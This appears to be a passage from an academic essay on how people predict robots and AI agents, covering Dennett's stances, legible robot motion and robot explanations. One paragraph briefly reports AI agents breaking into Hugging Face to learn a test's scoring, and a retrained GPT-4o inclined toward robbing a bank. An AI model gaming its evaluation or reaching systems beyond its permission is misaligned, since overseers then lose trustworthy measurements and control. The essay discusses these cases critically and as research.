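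Strasser and Wilby think the design stance credits such a machine with too little, because it acts in rational patterns within the area it was designed for, while the intentional stance credits it with too much. The intentional stance can suggest that the machine has the full range of human thought. Some philosophers also hold that anything able to act intentionally could be responsible for what it does, but Strasser and Wilby think it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down in the middle of an important task.

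These are weak reasons for abandoning Dennett's three stances. As Strasser and Wilby acknowledge, Dennett did not think that the intentional stance makes a system a moral agent, and he had a separate "personal stance" for that. He also did not require a system to choose its own goals. The chess computer's opponent assumes that it wants checkmate, a goal its programmers gave it. The AI-stance therefore looks like the intentional stance with the added assumptions that the machine's goals are fixed and that it is rational only within a certain area.

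Assuming that an agent's goals are fixed can change what someone predicts it will do. Suppose an agent is asked to book a flight to a conference, then finds out that the conference has been cancelled. A human assistant would probably ask whether the trip was still necessary. Someone who takes the AI-stance should expect the agent to find a good fare and book it anyway. That would be a useful warning if agents really behave that way. But a language model trained on human conversation might well stop and ask, in which case the intentional stance would have given the better prediction.

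The AI-stance also requires the user to know the machine's goal, which is the same problem as deciding which design to rely on. One could say that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had the goal of doing well in the test, and that learning about the scoring was a means to it. This fits the AI-stance well, but someone who knew only the goal would not have known that the agents would choose this means. The retrained GPT-4o fits less well, because neither its trainers nor its users had given it a goal that robbing a bank would serve.

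Assuming that a machine always chooses the best means to a fixed end would also mislead people about its errors. A model that solves a hard problem and then fails an easier version of it is not choosing the best means. Strasser and Wilby could reply that the easier problem lies outside the area the model was designed for. But they would have to show where that area ends, and developers offer language models for almost any task that involves text.

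Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) try to avoid exaggerating what these systems are without adding another stance. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, they suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue the goals people give it with some independence, but without humanlike motives or moral responsibility. They recommend judging each capacity separately, so that evidence of skilful planning does not count as evidence of understanding or feeling.

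A user can take Dennett's design stance towards the software around a model, and his intentional stance towards the model itself on tasks it usually does well. Neither stance helps much with a task the user hasn't seen the model do until they have tried it a few times.

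## What makes a robot's next action easier to anticipate

People may fail to predict a robot's next action because they don't know what triggered its behavior, what goal it is moving towards, or why it did something earlier. If so, giving them the missing information should help. Providing each kind of information therefore also tests whether its absence was why their predictions failed.

### Seeing what the robot responds to

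A robot that turns its head for no visible reason looks erratic, but the same turn looks like an ordinary response if the observer can see that somebody has just come through the door. Schadenberg and colleagues used videos of a robot to test the effect of seeing the cause. Some viewers could see what caused the robot's actions, while others could not, either because something blocked their view of the cause or because there was no cause.

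Viewers who could not see what caused the robot's responses rated it as more unpredictable and less competent than did viewers who could. Each response still had a cause when something blocked the view, and only the viewers' information differed.

Schadenberg and colleagues also asked whether the robot seemed less competent because it seemed unpredictable. In a mediation analysis, accounting for differences in unpredictability ratings removed some, but not all, of the difference in competence ratings, a result known as partial mediation. The remaining difference may have come from viewers who thought the robot was making mistakes, such as reacting to something that was not there.

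The experimenters controlled what viewers saw, but not how unpredictable they found the robot, so the order of viewers' judgments is less certain than the analysis suggests. A viewer might have first decided that the robot was incompetent and then rated it as unpredictable for that reason. Viewers also had little time to learn the robot's habits. A consent form from Schadenberg and colleagues, apparently for this experiment, describes a 70-second video.

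They propose that the robot detect when a person may have missed the thing it is about to respond to, and do something extra to make its response predictable, such as pointing at the door before turning. This would help when the cause is hidden but not when it is absent, because the robot would then have nothing to point at. The robot would also have to keep track of what people can see. Thellman and Ziemke described the reverse problem, in which people have to keep track of what a robot can detect.

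### Predictable motion and legible motion

Observers often do not know where a robot is going. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes *predictable* motion from *legible* motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if someone who does not know the goal can infer it from the movement early and with confidence.

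Both definitions use a cost, *C*, which is lower the more efficient a path seems to the observer. For a path ξ,

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−*C*(ξ))

so the most efficient path to a known goal is also the most predictable. Legibility is an average over the whole movement, from the start to the finishing time *T*:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ *P*(*G* | ξ up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *P* is the probability the observer assigns to the true goal *G* after watching the movement up to time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) makes early moments count more, and one simple choice is *T* − *t*.

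The model finds *P* by comparing how much closer the robot has come to each possible goal. If *V*(*S*) is the lowest cost of reaching a goal from the start and *V*(*Q*) is the lowest cost from the robot's current position, the goal's probability is proportional to exp(*V*(*S*) − *V*(*Q*)) multiplied by the probability the observer gave that goal beforehand.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug that is 40 centimetres ahead of its hand and 10 to the right. A bowl is equally far ahead, but 10 centimetres to the left. The hand can go straight to the mug, or it can first swing out to a point 20 centimetres ahead and 20 to the right. Either movement takes four seconds, and if the hand swings out, it reaches that point after two. The observer initially considers both objects equally likely targets. The cost of a path is its length in units of 10 centimetres.

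After two seconds on the straight path, the hand is 20.6 centimetres from the mug and 25.0 from the bowl. The difference is 0.44 units, so the observer gives the mug a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−0.44)), or 61%. On the other path the distances are 22.4 and 36.1 centimetres, and the probability is 80%.

| | Straight reach | Reach that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the path | 41 cm | 51 cm |
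| Probability of the mug after 1 second | 54% | 65% |
| After 2 seconds | 61% | 80% |
| After 3 seconds | 73% | 83% |
| Legibility | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Predictability, with the straight reach as 1 | 1 | 0.39 |

(The legibility scores average the probabilities at the start and after each of the first three seconds, with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1.)

A detour can make a robot's goal clearer but its path less expected. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this conflict for two adjacent targets, where the straight line is efficient but ambiguous. Dragan and colleagues' experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. Paths with higher legibility scores made the goal clearer to people, both for a moving point and for a robot reaching for an object.

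The cost function also supplies an explicit assumption about how a goal leads to action, which Datteri found missing from Dennett's account. The assumption is only that the robot will be efficient, but it gives a definite prediction that an experimenter can check.

### How far to exaggerate

Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up, *Generating Legible Motion*, describes a program that starts with the most predictable path and changes it in small steps to make it more legible. With two possible goals, the program could keep widening the path indefinitely. Each wider swing scores slightly better, however odd it looks, because the formula assumes that the observer is still comparing the same two goals. A real observer might decide that the robot is malfunctioning or going somewhere else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how unpredictable the path can become.

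To find the best limit, the researchers showed people slow videos of a point moving towards one of two goals. Each person saw one path, stopped the video as soon as they felt sure, and named the goal. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The analysis covered 297 people and seven limits, from 0 (the most predictable path) to 320.

The limit significantly affected legibility (F(6, 290) = 12.57, p < .001). Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the most predictable path, and the average score was highest at 40. The score did not fall significantly at the highest limits, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected it to. At 320, though, people tended either to guess near the beginning or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them.

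They then showed 90 other people only the first half of a path, with a limit of 0, 40 or 320. People again named the goal and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Confidence, adjusted to count confident wrong answers against a path, was higher at 40 than at 320. (The published p value, 0.45, is probably a misprint, since t(57) = 2.43 corresponds to about .02.) People who saw the most exaggerated path were much more inclined to believe that the point was heading for neither goal (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001).

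These experiments are unusual because they measured predictive accuracy. But participants had only two answers to choose from, so guessing would be right half the time. They also predicted where the point would end up rather than what it would do in the next second.

In these results, unpredictable behaviour did not always weaken understanding. A moderate departure from the expected path helped people understand what the point was doing, because it made sense for only one of the two goals. When a large departure made sense for neither goal, people began to doubt both. The two cases resemble a robot that cheats to win and one that moves endlessly between two keys.

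Legible motion also helps people work alongside a robot. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) found that legible motion led to more fluent teamwork than predictable motion. Motion planned only to reach the goal and avoid collisions could harm coordination, which made the work less efficient and lowered people's opinion of the collaboration. According to *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), other studies have found that legible motion can make people feel safer and more comfortable with a robot and trust it more.

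The method has limits even in simple scenes. If the mug stood between two other objects, swinging to either side would suggest that the robot was reaching for the wrong object, so a straight path would be the most legible. If an obstacle stood near the mug, the most legible path might pass closer to it than a bystander would expect. For an arm with many joints, nobody knows exactly which movements people consider efficient, and Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier work suggested that observers disagree. The two researchers propose that a robot could learn a particular user's expectations from demonstrations, or that users could get used to the robot's way of moving.

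A person who meets a robot in a hallway mostly needs to know which side it will pass on, so its destination may also be the wrong thing to reveal. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) hypothesizes that people will infer a robot's intent faster and more accurately if its motion reveals the passing side rather than the goal.

Knowing a robot's goal does not prevent every surprise. Participants in the Robot House study knew that Fetch was taking cups to the kitchen, yet its recovery turns puzzled them. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that abrupt changes of plan, jitter or an implausible recovery can still violate expectations. It recommends that, as uncertainty increases, a robot's movements and fallback behaviour become more predictable and include cues about its next action.

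### Announcements and explanations

A robot can also announce what it is about to do, which makes its next action predictable even if it chooses its actions at random. Suppose Clocky picks at random between running away and jumping on its owner, but beeps once before running and twice before jumping. The owner can then predict every action a second in advance without understanding the clock any better. An explanation given after an action helps people predict the next one only if it contains something that will still be true then.

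*Mitigating Unpredictable Robot Actions for Fluent Human-Robot Interaction*, Prümm's master's thesis at the University of Twente, tested two kinds of warning. Either the robot made a foreshadowing movement before it acted unpredictably, or the observer learned about changes before interacting with it. Participants then rated the robot's predictability and trustworthiness, and the analysis found no evidence that either warning worked.

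Prümm concluded that the experiment might need a different design and that the ideas were still worth pursuing. One reason to agree is that the ratings measured only how predictable the robot seemed to participants. Asking them to forecast the movement after each warning would have tested the warnings more directly.

Explanations can make a delay more acceptable without making it easier to predict. *How to Make Robots Seem Less Creepy* (Waytz and Norton, 2014) describes a study of online travel and dating services that displayed messages about their effort, such as "We are now searching 100 sites for you". Customers who waited 30 seconds with such a message were slightly more satisfied than those who got their results immediately. A similar message from Fetch saying it was still calculating a path might have spared participants some guesswork about its pauses, but they would not have learned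 from it when to expect the next one.

A good explanation also has to fit what people expect from the robot, which depends partly on its appearance. Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three household robots. Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has a gripper, scores about 10 out of 100 for human likeness, Nao scores 46, and the android Nadine scores 97. Participants read about ten actions, such as suggesting a nearby café, and wrote the explanation they would expect the robot to give for each.

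Kopecka and Such classed most of the 1,800 explanations as anthropomorphic, meaning they implied mental capacities such as perceiving, thinking or wanting. The share was 64% for the Toyota robot, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Anthropomorphic explanations had a weak but statistically significant correlation with human likeness (ρ = .176, p = .018). People were more likely to expect the Toyota robot to mention sensors or scanning. They were less likely to expect a more humanlike robot to say its user had told it to act.

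The high percentages depend on how the researchers classified the answers. They counted "The fridge was empty" as anthropomorphic because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it implies a desire. Neither sentence mentions a mind, and a person taking the design stance could use either. An answer that the dark had triggered the robot's sensors counted as non-anthropomorphic, although it also describes a robot responding to its surroundings. Only four explanations mentioned a feeling, and only two a choice between alternatives.

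This objection is weaker for the difference between the robots, because the same rules applied to all three. But Kopecka and Such looked for many correlations without correcting for the chance that some would arise by accident, and they call for another study to confirm the findings. The actions were also ordinary chores, and people might have different expectations of a robot that had just stopped and turned round.

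The explanations in this experiment differ in how useful they would be for anticipating a robot's next action, although participants didn't have to predict anything. If a robot makes lunch because "It was a regular meal time", its owner can expect lunch at the same time tomorrow. If it goes shopping because the fridge was empty, the owner can check the fridge to tell when it will go again. A participant who expected Nadine to be "fed up of being inside" could predict very little from that explanation unless they could also tell when she would next be fed up.

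Kopecka and Such suggest using less anthropomorphic explanations for robots whose abilities people are likely to overestimate. For example, if a robot says it "saw" an empty fridge, its owner may expect it to notice mould on the cheese too. If it says that a sensor registered no weight on the shelf, the owner has a better idea of what it will miss. Kopecka and Such measured which explanations people expected, but not which ones they would prefer or find most useful. To find out which explanations improve prediction, an experimenter could give groups of people different explanations for the same surprising action and ask each group what the robot will do next time.

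### The case for some unpredictability

Waytz and Norton argue that robots in social and emotional jobs should be somewhat unpredictable. They point out that when someone is kind one day and unkind the next, others wonder why. An inconsistent robot would likewise hold people's attention and make them want to understand it. This again involves effectance motivation, but here designers would exploit it rather than treat it as a frustration to relieve.

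Waytz and Norton's main evidence is a five-month study of toddlers and a robotic assistant at an early-education centre. By their account, the children interacted most positively with the robot when its behaviour varied, and their interactions deteriorated when it was predictable. Mubin and Bartneck cite similar findings that unpredictable software agents kept people engaged and that some owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, enjoyed not knowing what it would do.

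But variety and unpredictability are different things. A robot that sings a different song each day of the week offers variety, but a child who has learned the order can predict every song. The toddlers may have liked having more to do with the robot, whether or not they could predict what it would do. An experiment could separate the effects of variety and unpredictability by comparing a robot that performs ten actions in a fixed order with one that performs the same ten at random.

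A robot can hold someone's attention without helping them understand it. A person may watch an erratic robot closely because they are curious or worried about what it will do. Mubin and Bartneck cite evidence that unpleasant events cause more lasting anxiety when people cannot predict them.

Their own experiment found that people were more patient with predictable robots. Each of the 23 participants whose data they analysed played the shooting game with two LEGO robots, one with a humanlike upper body and one without. The robots either obeyed every command, reversed one particular command, made random errors, or made random errors and then corrected them with an apology. Each group had only about six people.

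People finished the game sooner with the predictable robots (p = .04) and gave fewer commands (p = .001). They also waited longer between commands (p < .001) and took longer to give a new command after an error (p = .02). The robot's humanlike body had no effect on any of these measures.

Mubin and Bartneck interpreted the longer waits as patience, but the waits could have other causes. People may rush to correct a robot that has unexpectedly turned the wrong way, while those who have learned to avoid the command "turn right" need time to plan three left turns instead. The obedient robot also made no mistakes, while both unpredictable ones made many, so people may have been reacting partly to the number of errors.

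A separate task measured patience more directly. Between games, participants compared pairs of tones, supposedly to calibrate the robot's hearing. The tones always differed, but the task ended only when participants reported that two were the same. People who had played with a predictable robot kept going longer (p = .05). They did this task after the driving was over, so the need to correct a wrong turn cannot explain the difference, though the number of errors still could.

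The unpredictable robots also seemed slightly more humanlike, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). If the effect is real, it matches Waytz and colleagues' finding that unpredictability raises ratings of mind. It would also mean that the same behaviour can make a robot seem more like a person and make people less willing to tolerate it.

Mubin and Bartneck attribute their result to the robot's role. It was there to carry out orders, and every mistake wasted the player's time. They contrast it with the cheating robot at Yale, which played a competitive game with people. Waytz and Norton make a similar distinction, suggesting that people may prefer unwavering robots for rote tasks.

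Predictability matters most when people rely on a robot to get something done, or when they could be hurt if they guess its next action wrong. When a partner can see the robot but does not know its goal, legible motion, which makes the goal clear early, is better than the most predictable path. Play, competition and companionship leave more room for surprises, because the user loses little by guessing wrong and may enjoy the surprise.

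The same kind of job can call for both predictable and varied behavior, though, so classifying robots by job is too crude. The toddlers responded well to a robot that varied its behavior, whereas *Predictable robots for autistic children* (2021) reports preliminary evidence that predictability helps keep autistic children in a state where they can learn. A robot for either group could also vary some actions and not others, perhaps choosing a new game every morning but always slowing down in the same way when a child comes near.
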